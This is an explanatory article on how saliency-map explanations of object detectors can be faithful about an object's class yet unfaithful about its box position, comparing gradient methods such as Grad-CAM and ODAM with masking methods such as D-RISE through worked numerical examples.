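# Why explanations of AI vision can be faithful about what a thing is and unfaithful about where it is

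## Outputs that name a thing, outputs that place it, and how explanations are tested

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds things in an image and gives each one a name and a position. Given a photo of a dog on a lawn, it might return the word "dog" with a score of 0.90, plus a tight rectangle around the animal, defined by the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges. One network produces the score and the edges in a single pass, and engineers usually treat them as a single detection, but the score relates to what the object is and the edges to where it is.

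An identity output, such as the dog score, specifies what something is. A location output specifies where something is or how it is oriented. Examples include box edges, the direction of a person's gaze, and the point on a screen where a software agent clicks.

Neither kind of output comes with an explanation. The usual way to get one is a saliency map, a heat map that assigns each part of an image an importance for one output. Researchers developed these maps mainly for image classifiers, which have only identity outputs. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) argued that a detector's box needs explaining as well as its label. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) drew separate maps for the class score and for each of the four box coordinates. A map may be right about the name but wrong about the place, so someone who checks it only against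 the name and then relies on it for the place could be misled without noticing.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, sort the techniques behind saliency maps into three groups, but the main divide is between gradient methods and perturbation methods. A gradient method computes importance from the derivatives of the output inside the network, which roughly measure how much the dog score would change if a feature became slightly stronger. A perturbation method hides or changes parts of the input and records how the output changes. The simplest version slides a blank patch across the photo and measures how far the score drops at each position.

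Gradient and perturbation methods can disagree even when both are implemented correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model whose output is 1 − e^(−5x), at x = 1. Removing the feature (x = 0) drops the output from 0.993 to zero. But the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, with a slope of only 0.034, so a plain gradient makes the feature look almost irrelevant. Perturbation methods avoid this problem, but they require many runs of the model on images with parts removed, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

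An explanation method has to start from a single number derived from the model's output. This number is the explained quantity, and the explanation should show what caused it. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) observe in *Attribution Through the Decoder* that the choice is easy in classification, because the model already gives a score for the predicted class. For a box, there is no obvious choice. A researcher could explain the left edge alone, the sum of the four coordinates, or how closely the whole box matches some reference box, and each choice can produce a different map of the same detection. Sarpong and Commey include the explained quantity in the first item of their checklist of what studies should report.

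Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model's output depends on. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) found no universally agreed definition. They show that an explanation can mislead even if it comes from a simple stand-in model whose predictions match the real model's near the input, which is one common definition of faithfulness. Suppose a credit-scoring model has learnt to mark down everyone from one ethnic group, most of whom have low incomes. A stand-in that uses only income may reproduce the scores quite well, and anyone who relies on its explanation will conclude that the real model is unbiased. Potyka and colleagues instead require the sign of a feature's importance to match whether the feature raises or lowers the output (qualitative faithfulness), and the size to match how much it does so (quantitative faithfulness).

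### Scoring a map by hand

Nobody has a list of the true causes of a network's output, so researchers test saliency maps indirectly. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores that are now standard. For the deletion score, researchers hide parts of the image in the map's order of importance, starting with the most important, and plot the output as they go. If the map correctly ranks the parts the output depends on, the output drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. For the insertion score, they start with an emptied image and restore the parts in the same order. With a good map, the output rises early, so a larger area is better.

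In a toy example with invented numbers, the dog photo has four patches, showing the head, the chest, the hindquarters and only grass. A saliency map for the dog score ranks them in that order. Hiding a patch means painting it grey.

| Hidden so far | nothing | head | + chest | + hindquarters | + grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog score | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives four trapezoids, each a quarter of the image wide. Averaging the two end heights of each gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.075 and 0.025, which add up to 0.90. The deletion score is the total area, which is a quarter of 0.90, or 0.225.

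The insertion test starts from an all-grey image and reveals the head first. If the dog score goes 0.00, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, the averages of consecutive scores are 0.30, 0.70, 0.825 and 0.875. These sum to 2.70, and dividing by four gives an insertion score of 0.675. A map that ranks the patches backwards, with grass first and the head last, gets a deletion score of 0.675 and an insertion score of 0.225.

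The deletion test can be repeated with the same photo and the same map, plotting the box instead of the name. The explained quantity is now the intersection over union (IoU) of the new box and the original one, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. If the head fills 15% of the original box, the chest 40% and the hindquarters 45%, and the detector keeps drawing a box around whatever part of the dog remains visible, then hiding the head leaves an IoU of 0.85. Hiding the chest as well leaves 0.45, and hiding the hindquarters too leaves no dog to detect, so the IoU falls to 0. The area under the curve is 0.45.

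A different map, which ranks the hindquarters first, then the chest, the head and the grass, does better on the box. The IoU falls from 1.00 to 0.55 to 0.15 to zero, giving an area of 0.30. It does badly on the name, because the dog score falls only from 0.90 to 0.85 to 0.65 while the head is in view, then to 0.05 and 0.00, giving an area of 0.50.

| Order of hiding | Deletion score, name | Deletion score, box |
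|---|---|---|
| Head, chest, hindquarters, grass | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Hindquarters, chest, head, grass | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Comparing down a column is fair, and it shows that the head-first map is better for the name and the hindquarters-first map is better for the box. Comparisons along a row are much less reliable, because the two curves start at different heights and fall for different reasons. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, note that these areas carry the units of the output, so a curve for a house price gives an area in money (and a curve for a box edge would give one in pixels). They prefer to measure against a straight line from the curve's first point to its last. That line encloses 0.45 for the dog score and 0.50 for the IoU. The head-first map then beats the line by 0.225 on the name but by only 0.05 on the box, while the hindquarters-first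 map beats it by 0.20 on the box and is 0.05 worse than the line on the name. This removes the difference in starting height, but not every difference between the two curves.

The tests also consider only how a map ranks the parts of an image, a limit that Hama and colleagues take from earlier critics. A map that gave the head a thousand times the importance of the chest would score the same as one that made the head only slightly more important. A good deletion score is therefore weak evidence of what Potyka and colleagues call quantitative faithfulness.

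### Two meanings of "localization"

The word "localization" has two common meanings in this literature. It can refer to the model's output, as when a detector outputs a dog's location. It can also refer to the heat map, which "localizes well" if most of its heat lies on the object. A pure classifier, which outputs no location, can still have heat maps that localize well in this second sense.

Both uses can appear in the same paper. In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) write that detection has to explain what an object is and where it is located, which concerns the output. They also list "spatial localization" among the qualities of a good saliency map. Petsiuk and colleagues draw the distinction explicitly in their paper on detectors. They write that researchers have used saliency maps to study the localization abilities that classifiers learn implicitly, whereas a detector expresses its localization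 decisions directly in its output.

"Overlap score" is a safer name for the heat-map sense, which measures how much of a saliency map lies on the annotated object. One version, the pointing game, counts a hit when the hottest point of the map falls inside the box a human drew. Rao and colleagues describe a finer version for images tiled into a grid. It divides the positive importance inside the target tile by the positive importance in the whole image, so a map with 70% of its positive importance in the target tile scores 0.7.

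An overlap score is an unreliable test of faithfulness, even though it's easy to compute and the pictures look right. It compares the map with a human's idea of the object, and the model may depend on something else. Petsiuk and colleagues use the example of a car on a road. If a classifier relies partly on the road to identify the car, a map that correctly highlights the road gets a lower score. A high overlap score also doesn't show how the detector placed the box. A heat map of the dog score can lie squarely on the dog while the detector uses a cue off to the side to set the left edge of the box.

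(A third usage can confuse things further. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, complains that heat maps show only "where" a model focuses and not "what" it perceives there. His "where" and "what" both describe the explanation. An explanation of a dog score is a "where" explanation in his sense, though the output it explains is an identity.)

### Places and numbers

A class label and a box edge differ in two ways. The label identifies an object while the edge helps locate it, and the label is chosen from a list while the edge is a number on a scale. In machine learning, predicting such a number is called regression, and it has difficulties unrelated to location. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

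| | Discrete (a choice from a list) | Continuous (a number on a scale) |
|---|---|---|
| **What** | Class label: "dog" | Remaining life of a machine, in hours |
| **Where** | Click point written as text tokens | Box edge, in pixels |

The two less familiar cells matter most. A model that predicts from a photo of a worn bearing how many hours the machine has left gives a continuous number, like the position of a box edge, but the number describes the machine's condition. The time of day that Bin Zaqy and Bent's models read off plant photos belongs in the same cell, as does the price of a house in Bangalore, one of the test problems of Hama and colleagues. The opposite cell contains the vision-language model that operates a computer and writes its next click as text, such as "412, 230". The answer is a place, but the model builds it from tokens, chunks of text picked one after another from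 a fixed vocabulary, which is the same kind of choice that gives "dog" rather than "cat".

Most of the obvious comparisons are between a class label and a box edge, which differ in two ways: the edge is a location, and it is predicted by regression. If a study finds that a method explains labels well and edges badly, the cause could be location. It could equally be regression, in which case the same method would also do badly on the worn bearing. Hama and colleagues give reasons to take the second possibility seriously. With a classifier, hiding the image usually drives the score towards zero. With a regression model, the output can rise and fall as inputs are hidden, and it need not be near zero at either end of the curve. It can even finish about where it began, although the inputs made a difference in between. Their work was on regression in general and did not involve bounding boxes.

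The click point allows the opposite check. If explanations of clicks go wrong in the same way as explanations of box edges, regression can't be the whole cause. This check is also imperfect, because a test that measures token probabilities could register a large change when the click has hardly moved. For example, "399" and "400" are neighbours on the screen but have no digits in common, while "412" and "498" are much further apart but share a first digit.

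### Three rival answers

A gap in the scores could have at least three causes, so it doesn't settle the empirical question of whether explanations are less faithful about place than about identity.

The model may use different evidence for the two outputs. In the toy case, the name depended on the head, while the box depended most on the hindquarters. Real detectors do something similar. Petsiuk and colleagues show an example in which a tap outside the predicted box helps a detector localize a sink. If this is all that's going on, the error lies with the person who takes a map of the class score for an explanation of the box, not with any method.

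Or the explanation method may suit one kind of output better than the other. Bin Zaqy and Bent describe networks that predict gaze as an arrow, and a later step keeps only the arrow's direction. A method that explains the arrow's raw coordinates can credit pixels that affect only its length and so have no effect on the predicted gaze. Such an explanation is unfaithful, but choosing a better quantity to explain can fix this without changing the model.

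The test itself may also create the gap. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a few important regions, since the score then drops fast, while insertion favours more diffuse maps. If maps for class scores tended to be compact and maps for boxes diffuse, deletion could favour the class-score explanations and insertion the box explanations. Results also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a flat colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, partly because a classifier can label an oval region pasted onto a plain background as a balloon.

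These answers make different predictions. If the model uses different evidence for each output, hiding some region should change one output and barely change the other, which can be tested without a saliency map. If the explanation method causes the gap, the gap should shrink when a researcher changes the method or the quantity being explained but keeps the same model and test. If the test causes the gap, the same maps from the same model should swap ranks when the researcher switches from deletion to insertion, or from grey to blur.

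Such comparisons are hard to control. Researchers often apply different methods at different depths of a network, and Rao and colleagues found that apparent differences between some methods essentially vanished when all were applied at the same layer. The three answers can also all be true at once, to degrees that vary with the kind of model. No single study seems to separate them across detectors, pose models, game-playing agents and vision-language models, so the evidence has to come from experiments that each control for only some of these factors.

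## Gradient explanations of class scores and box edges

Gradient explanations of detectors mostly descend from Grad-CAM, a method for explaining image classifiers that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It starts from the network's feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers (activations) that are high wherever the image contains some learnt pattern, such as fur or a curved edge. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, whose patterns tend to correspond to object parts and whose grid still preserves positions. To explain a dog score, it works as follows:

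1. Run the photo through the network and take the dog score, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every activation in every feature map.
3. Average the gradients of each feature map over all positions, which gives one weight per feature map. The fur map gets a large weight if more fur would raise the dog score.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
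5. Set every negative value to zero, an operation known as ReLU, and stretch the grid over the photo.

In symbols, with Aₖ for feature map k, wₖ for its weight and y for the score:

wₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

### Why every dog lights up

Step 3 discards the position of each gradient. The only position information in step 4 comes from the feature maps, which show where the fur is but not which parts of it affected the model's output.

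This often does no harm for a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a captioning model, and the map for one caption marked every kite and every person in the photo, which is reasonable for a caption about kites and people. Some classifiers average each feature map over the whole image before computing the score. Their gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing, as Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

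A detector scores each object separately, and in this case the averaging matters. Suppose a photo shows a dog on the left, grass in the middle and another dog on the right, and we want to explain only the left dog's score. The example below uses invented numbers and a single feature map, for fur.

| | Left dog | Grass | Right dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur activation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient of the left dog's score | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
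| Grad-CAM (average gradient 0.3) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gradient times activation, cell by cell | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

The dog on the right has no effect on the left dog's score, yet Grad-CAM's map for that score marks both dogs equally. Zhao and Chan show the same thing in a real detector, where the Grad-CAM map for one person highlights all the people in the picture.

The last row of the table is HiResCAM, the remedy Draelos and Carin propose for classifiers. They prove that it is exact for a convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. There, the score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the gradients are the weights, so the products in the map add up to the score minus the constant.

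Zhao and Chan's method for detectors, ODAM, also keeps a separate weight for each position:

wₖ(i, j) = Φ(∂Y/∂Aₖ)(i, j)

H(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) )

Y is any single number that belongs to one detection, and H is the resulting heat map. Φ is a Gaussian blur whose width depends on the size of the detected object. It averages each gradient with its near neighbours because raw gradients are noisy. ODAM still averages gradients, but over a small neighbourhood instead of the whole image.

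Petsiuk and colleagues concluded that gradient methods give poor maps for the score of a single detection. ODAM answers this fairly well, since its maps mostly stay on one object and did better than Petsiuk's on deletion and insertion in Zhao and Chan's tests. But the HiResCAM proof doesn't extend to ODAM, because a detector usually has several more layers between the feature maps and its outputs, so treating Y as a weighted sum of activations is an assumption.

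### Five maps for one detection

Y can be the class score or any one of the four box edges, so there are five maps for the detection of the dog on the lawn. Each takes about two milliseconds to compute.

Zhao and Chan made gradient maps for the class scores and box edges predicted by FCOS, a detector that predicts each edge as a distance from a central point. In their examples, the class maps concentrate on the middle of the object and the edge maps on its outer parts. They also examined two photos where the detector misplaced the right edge of a surfboard. The map for that edge highlighted a person's leg in one photo and the sea horizon in the other.

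Other tools also explain the class and the box separately. *ODSmoothGrad* (2023) produces separate maps for the class and the box parameters of two older detectors, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for comparing gradient explanations of detectors, explains a box with four maps, one per coordinate.

### What a negative value means

The ReLU step comes from classification, and there it has a reasonable defence. A class score has a direction, since higher means more dog. A cell with a negative value lowers the score, and Selvaraju and colleagues argue that such cells probably belong to other categories, perhaps a cat in the same photo. Someone who wants to know why the network said "dog" can do without the cat. (Negative evidence is still informative. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients to find regions whose removal would make the network more confident.)

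Unlike a class score, the number that sets a box edge's position does not rise with the evidence for an object. A negative gradient means only that a stronger feature would make that number smaller, and a feature that pulls an edge inwards matters as much to its final position as one that pushes it outwards.

Suppose that three cells have activations of 1, 2 and 1, and that the gradients of an edge with respect to them are 0.5, −0.75 and 0. Ignoring the blur, the products are 0.5, −1.5 and 0, so the middle cell has three times the effect of the first, in the opposite direction. ReLU changes the map to 0.5, 0 and 0, which makes the cell with the largest effect look the same as the cell with no effect. The three products add up to −1, so together the cells move the edge inwards, but the map shows only the cell that moves it outwards.

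Plain Grad-CAM does even worse on these numbers. The average gradient is about −0.08, so every cell gets a negative value and ReLU sets the whole map to zero.

Zhao and Chan discuss the problem in an appendix. They asked ten users to compare four ways of treating the sign. Each user answered 20 questions, five for each edge of the box, and ranked the four maps from best to worst explanation of the predicted box. The table also shows how each treatment affects the three cells.

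| Treatment | Three-cell map | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive values only | 0.5, 0, 0 | 37.5% | 2.06 |
| Reverse the sign, then keep positive values only | 0, 1.5, 0 | 11.5% | 3.01 |
| Keep both signs, in different colours | 0.5, −1.5, 0 | 32.0% | 2.39 |
| Ignore the sign (absolute value) | 0.5, 1.5, 0 | 19.0% | 2.55 |

The version that keeps only positive values had the best average rank, and its lead over the two-colour map was statistically significant (p = 0.004). Zhao and Chan conclude that it is the most useful version for users. That may be right, but the ranking measures what people like. The users couldn't see what the network had computed, and in FCOS the positive values tend to lie on the object's extremities, where most people would expect the evidence for an edge to be. Even so, the two versions that keep evidence in both directions together took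 51% of the first places.

Another reason to distrust ReLU here is that its effect depends on how the box is encoded. FCOS measures the left edge as a distance outwards from the centre, so a larger number means a bigger box. *DExT* converts the detector's outputs to image coordinates before it computes gradients, so a larger number for the left edge means that the edge has moved right and the box has shrunk. For the same detector and box, applying ReLU to the FCOS distance keeps the features that expand the box on the left, while applying it to the image coordinate keeps those that shrink it. A map that ignores the sign, or shows both signs, doesn't have this problem, because changing the convention at most swaps the two colours.

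Researchers sometimes merge the edge maps into one, which can hide these choices. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) follows Zhao and Chan's procedure for the four coordinates, divides each map by its own maximum and adds the maps together. An edge with very little positive evidence then counts as much as one with a lot.

### Do the name and the box rest on different evidence?

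The edge maps suggest that detectors use different parts of an image to name an object and to draw its box, but a flawed method could produce the same pattern. An older paper, *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (Cao and Johnson, 2021), offers a partial check. It studied four convolutional detectors of the time (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and FCOS), which have separate "heads", the final parts of the network that compute the class and the box.

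Cao and Johnson adjusted the pixels of synthetic images until the detectors output the objects they had specified. When they required only the right classes from Mask R-CNN, the images filled with object parts that had no clear overall structure. Requiring only the right boxes produced blobs in the right places with a rough outline, such as a bird's body and beak. Saliency maps for real photos also showed the class head relying on local features, like animals' heads and the texture of hair, and the box head on boundaries, corners and overall structure.

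Cao and Johnson's most useful experiment did not need a saliency map. They used style transfer to replace the texture of each object in a standard set of photos, leaving the background alone. The class probability fell for objects of every size, and most sharply for large ones. The IoU of the predicted and correct boxes changed much less, and rose slightly. So texture matters a good deal for the class but little for the box, at least in the two detectors they tested this way (RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN). The experiment shows less about what the box does depend on. Cao and Johnson suggest that the restyling sharpened the objects' boundaries, which would explain the small improvement.

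Detectors have changed since then. DETR (2020) uses a transformer, a network that computes "attention" weights, which set how much each part of the image contributes to each prediction. In its standard form, DETR predicts the class and the box from the same attention layers, so one might expect the two outputs to share more of their evidence.

*Decoupled DETR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) used separate copies of the part of DETR that makes predictions, one for the class and one for the box. The box copy's attention maps concentrated more on the edges of objects than the class copy's did. A refined version of the design improved a DETR variant by 4.5 points of average precision, a standard accuracy measure. The gain fits the idea that the two tasks benefit from different features, although the design included other changes. The results are weaker evidence about an ordinary DETR, because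 separating the copies allows them to diverge. Attention maps are also a doubtful guide to what a model uses. Zhao and Chan found cases in which DETR's attention covered surrounding objects that had little influence on the class score, as measured by ODAM.

Yamauchi and colleagues tested DETR without splitting it. Their method adds patches of the photo to an empty image and favours those that best restore the original detection. They measure this by multiplying agreement on the box by agreement on the class, with a setting that controls how much each counts. For one surfboard, the explanation highlighted the front and rear of the board when weighted towards the box, and the rear and the sea outside the box when weighted towards the class.

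In another of their examples, an apple, weighting the box highlighted the area near the apple's outline, while weighting the class also highlighted other apples in the photo. The score takes the best match among all the detector's candidate boxes, and when position hardly counts, a candidate on a different apple matches nearly as well. DETR therefore may not have used the other apples to identify this one. Yamauchi and colleagues give much the same explanation. The surfboard is a better example of DETR using different evidence for class and position, though it's still a single photo.

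### Evidence outside the box

The sea around the surfboard is context, meaning evidence from outside the object. A heat map can mark the sea without showing what the model detects there, which was Fel's complaint. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues address this in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* by treating each channel of the network as a "concept". They start from the class score of one box and pass it backwards through the layers, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. Following only the share that passes through one channel gives a heat map for that concept, and the images in which that channel matters most suggest what the channel represents.

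They then computed a context score for each concept, the fraction of its positive importance that falls outside the object's box. To check the scores, they altered the backgrounds of images and measured how much the importance of each concept changed. Their context scores correlated with these changes at 0.69, compared with 0.25 for scores based on Grad-CAM.

The detector YOLOv6 relies partly on dogs to recognise frisbees. When Dreyer and colleagues painted the dog out of a photo, the detector missed the frisbee. Painting out a dog changes many things at once, so they also switched off the dog concepts inside the network. This lowered the frisbee score by only about 6% when a dog was present, and made no significant difference when there was none. Surfboard detections depended on people in a similar way. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear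 with a surfboard, and switching off the person concepts hurt surfboard detections more than switching off the surfboard concepts hurt person detections.

Dreyer and colleagues trace only the class score, not the box edges, so their results don't show whether the dog also affects where the detector draws the frisbee's box. Yamauchi and colleagues trained a DETR on images in which a square marker usually sat just outside the object's box, and its accuracy fell from 83 to 35 when they tested it without markers. But their accuracy measure requires both the right class and a good enough box, so the drop doesn't show whether the class, the box or both depended on the marker.

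A faithful class map and a faithful edge map of the same detection can therefore look quite different. If the sea helps a detector name a surfboard and a swimmer's leg helps it place the right edge, the class map should include the sea and the edge map should include the leg. Applying a ReLU, however, can make an edge map unfaithful by removing the cell with the largest effect on that edge. Keeping the sign corrects this without changing the detector.

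## Masking explanations of detections

Gradient methods need access to a detector's internal activations. D-RISE, the perturbation method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, needs only the images that go in and the detections that come out, so it also works on a commercial model whose insides are secret. It extends RISE from classifiers to detectors. To explain the detection of the dog on the lawn, it works as follows:

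1. Write the detection down as a target, made up of the four box coordinates, a class list with 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else, and an objectness of 1. (Objectness is a score that some detectors compute for how likely a box is to contain an object of any kind.)
2. Make several thousand random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, in which every cell is on or off with equal probability. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the photo, smoothing between cells, and crop it at a random offset.
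3. Multiply the photo by each mask, which blanks out the cells that are off, and run the detector on the result.
4. For each masked photo, compare the target with every candidate box that the detector proposes. The highest similarity becomes the mask's weight.
5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them all up. Regions that tend to be visible when the weight is high come out bright.

RISE doesn't need step 4, because a classifier always gives a dog score. A detector proposes a different set of boxes for each masked photo, so D-RISE has to find the box that best matches the original dog detection.

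The target can also be a detection that the detector never made. When a detector missed a backpack, Petsiuk and colleagues used the detection it should have made as the target, and the resulting map highlighted the straps. A gradient method couldn't have done this, because there was no output to start from. D-RISE is slow, however. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per photo for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN, although the same runs can be used to explain every detection in the photo.

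### One weight for three factors

The similarity in step 4 is a product:

similarity = IoU of the two boxes × cosine similarity of the two class lists × objectness of the candidate

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two class lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. D-RISE omits the objectness factor for detectors that don't produce an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN. Petsiuk and colleagues multiplied the factors to act like a logical "and", so one low factor makes the overall similarity low.

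Multiplying the scores makes sense for explaining a detection as a whole, but it mixes evidence about what the object is with evidence about where it is. Suppose one mask hides a dog's hindquarters. The box shrinks but most of the class evidence remains, so the weight is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Another mask hides the head, which weakens the class evidence but barely moves the box. Its weight is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, which is also 0.36.

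An example with eight masks shows how this affects the map. The masks cover every combination of showing or hiding the dog's head, its hindquarters and a patch of grass. In this example, the grass makes no difference. When the whole dog is visible, the IoU and the cosine are 1 and the objectness is 0.8. When both parts of the dog are hidden, every factor is zero. Each region is visible under four masks, and the table gives the average weight of those four. These averages rank the regions in the same order as the sum in step 5.

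| Weight used | Head | Hindquarters | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| IoU only | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Class cosine only | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The combined map marks the head and the hindquarters equally. That is correct for the detection as a whole, but nobody could tell from it that the head mainly supports the name and the hindquarters mainly support the box. Using one factor at a time separates them, and it costs almost nothing, because the same masked photos and candidate boxes serve for all three maps. (The grass gets 0.38 instead of zero because some of the masks that show it also show the dog. Only the differences between regions mean anything in a D-RISE map.)

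Yamauchi and colleagues use a setting, α, to shift weight between the box and the class, which partly achieves this separation. Their score is IoU^(1−α) × cosine^α, where α runs from 0 (box only) to 1 (class only). At α = 0.5, the two masks above still tie at 0.67. At α = 0.01, the mask that shrinks the box scores 0.50 and the mask that damages the class evidence scores 0.89.

Petsiuk and colleagues have another way to explain where a detector puts a box. When a detector labeled an umbrella correctly but placed its box badly, they made one map for the predicted box and one for the correct box, then subtracted one from the other. The difference suggested that the umbrella's handle had made the box too large. Both targets have the same label, so much of the class evidence should cancel out.

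Published maps also differ in which factors they use. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) adapts D-RISE to the default version of the detector YOLOv8 by relying on the IoU and the objectness, so its maps explain the box more than the class. *BSED* (2023) keeps the IoU but replaces the cosine with the candidate's score for the target class. This can matter because the cosine also depends on how probability is spread over the other classes. Suppose a mask lowers the dog's probability to 0.6. The cosine is 0.83 if the remaining 0.4 all goes to "cat", but 0.99 if it is spread evenly over forty classes. The dog's score is 0.6 in both cases.

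### When the detection disappears

Explaining the IoU alone creates a new problem. If a mask hides enough of the dog, the detector no longer finds it, so there is no predicted box from which to compute the IoU.

In the table above, a lost detection counts as an IoU of zero, which can be misleading. Suppose that hiding the head lowers the dog score to just below the detection threshold but would hardly have moved the box. The IoU still drops from 0.9 to zero, so a map meant to explain the box's position marks the head as essential, when hiding it mainly affected the class score.

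D-RISE largely avoids this because it uses the candidate boxes before the detector discards the weak ones. But if IoU alone determines the best match, that match can be any box in roughly the right position, including a low-confidence candidate for "sheep" or one for the bench behind the dog. The IoU may then stay high even when all the evidence for the dog is masked, so the map understates the importance of the regions that mattered. Giving the class a small weight hardly helps, because at α = 0.01 a candidate with a class cosine of 0.01 still keeps 95% of its score.

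*On Thin Ice* (2025), which studies a detector for conservation monitoring, matches the detections before and after each change by both class and IoU, so a bench can't be matched to the dog. But if a mask makes the detector label the dog a wolf without moving the box, the dog has no match, and the problem of the missing box returns. Ignoring such masks only partly solves this, because the remaining masks are the ones that left the class evidence mostly intact.

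It may be better to pick the candidate using the full similarity score, then record its IoU separately, along with how often no candidate was good enough. That would give one map of whether the detector still finds the dog and another of where it puts the box when it does.

Even a clean IoU map combines the movements of all four edges. If a box loses half its width, the IoU is 0.5 whether the left or the right edge moved. IoU also depends on the object's size. If one edge moves inwards by 10 pixels, the IoU is 0.5 for a box 20 pixels wide and 0.95 for a box 200 pixels wide. Someone who wants to explain one edge, as Zhao and Chan do with gradients, should record how far that edge moved in pixels.

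### What the mask adds to the picture

A mask removes evidence, but it also puts something in its place, and the detector responds to both. The clearest recent demonstration comes from flood mapping. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that labels each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. They hid parts of the images with patches of different sizes and shapes, filled in five different ways, and got contradictory maps from the same network:

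- When they filled patches with the darkest value in the image, the maps marked the background as more important than the water. Water looks dark on radar, so the patches themselves resembled water. Deleting the regions that these maps ranked highest did little damage to the prediction.
- When they used the average value of the background, the water supported the prediction in some groups of images and counted against it in others.
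- When they shuffled the pixels inside each patch, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement, the importance gathered along the boundaries between water and background.

The fill also affected Schlegel and Hänsch's deletion test. The network labelled any region filled with random noise as water, so they had to replace water with average background and background with average water.

The result for shuffled pixels may also apply to detectors, because Cao and Johnson found that the part of a detector that draws the box relies on boundaries and corners. But Schlegel and Hänsch measured class probabilities, not box coordinates, so applying their results to boxes is conjecture.

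A plausible conjecture is that masks pull box edges towards themselves. A blank cell across the dog's flank creates a straight line that wasn't in the photo. The detector might put the box edge there, even if enough of the dog is still visible for the label to stay the same. The IoU would then fall because of the new line, not because the hidden fur mattered. Blurring avoids the sharp line, but it also softens the dog's real outline, which might also move the box edge.

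The closest evidence on boxes comes from Petsiuk and colleagues, who trained YOLOv3 on photos with a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot inside the box, the detector drew a narrower box. So an added mark can move a box edge, at least in a detector that has learnt to rely on that mark. Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary masks move box edges in ordinary detectors.

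The effect may be small. D-RISE's masks have soft borders and random offsets, so the artificial edges fall in different places each time and may average out. Yamauchi and colleagues also found nearly identical insertion and deletion curves when they compared blank and blurred patches for their own method. However, they used the combined score, in which a modest shift in one box edge would be hard to notice. *On Thin Ice* compares blanking, noise and blur on a detector, but measures their effect on confidence, not position.

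A researcher could easily test this directly by covering the same strip beside the dog's left flank with a blank patch, then a blurred one, then noise, and recording the class score and the position of the box's left edge each time. If the edge moves to the border of the blank patch but stays in place with the other two, the blank fill caused the shift.

The size of the cells also matters. On a photo 640 pixels wide, a cell in a 16 by 16 grid is 40 pixels across. That is probably fine enough to show that a dog's face matters for the label "dog". But a single cell can cover both the dog's outline and a strip of background beside it, so the map can't show which of them the detector used to place the edge of the box. Petsiuk and colleagues tried 30 by 30 grids for some photos, but the maps became speckled because finer grids need more masks. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey, describes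 a method called BODEM that moves from coarse masks to fine ones.

It may also be possible to avoid painting over the photo. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) switches off the parts of the network that correspond to the hidden region, so the network never receives an image unlike those it was trained on. The method was designed for image classifiers, and it is an open question whether it would leave the edges of a detector's boxes undisturbed.

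### Evidence that works only in combination

*Making Sense of Dependence* points out that a method can miss important regions if it hides only one at a time. Hiding one eye or the mouth may hardly change a model's output for a face, so each looks unimportant when tested alone, even though hiding both may change the output a great deal.

Boxes are especially prone to this because, as Yamauchi and colleagues note, at least two points are needed to fix a box's size. In a simple example, a surfboard is divided into three equal parts, and a detector draws the smallest box around whatever parts it can find.

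| Visible parts | IoU with the full box |
|---|---|
| Any one part | 0.33 |
| Front and middle | 0.67 |
| Middle and rear | 0.67 |
| Front and rear | 1.00 |

Each part has the same value on its own. The front and rear together give the whole box, which is worth 0.33 more than the sum of their separate values. This surplus is called their interaction. The front and middle have no interaction, because their combined value of 0.67 equals the sum of their separate values.

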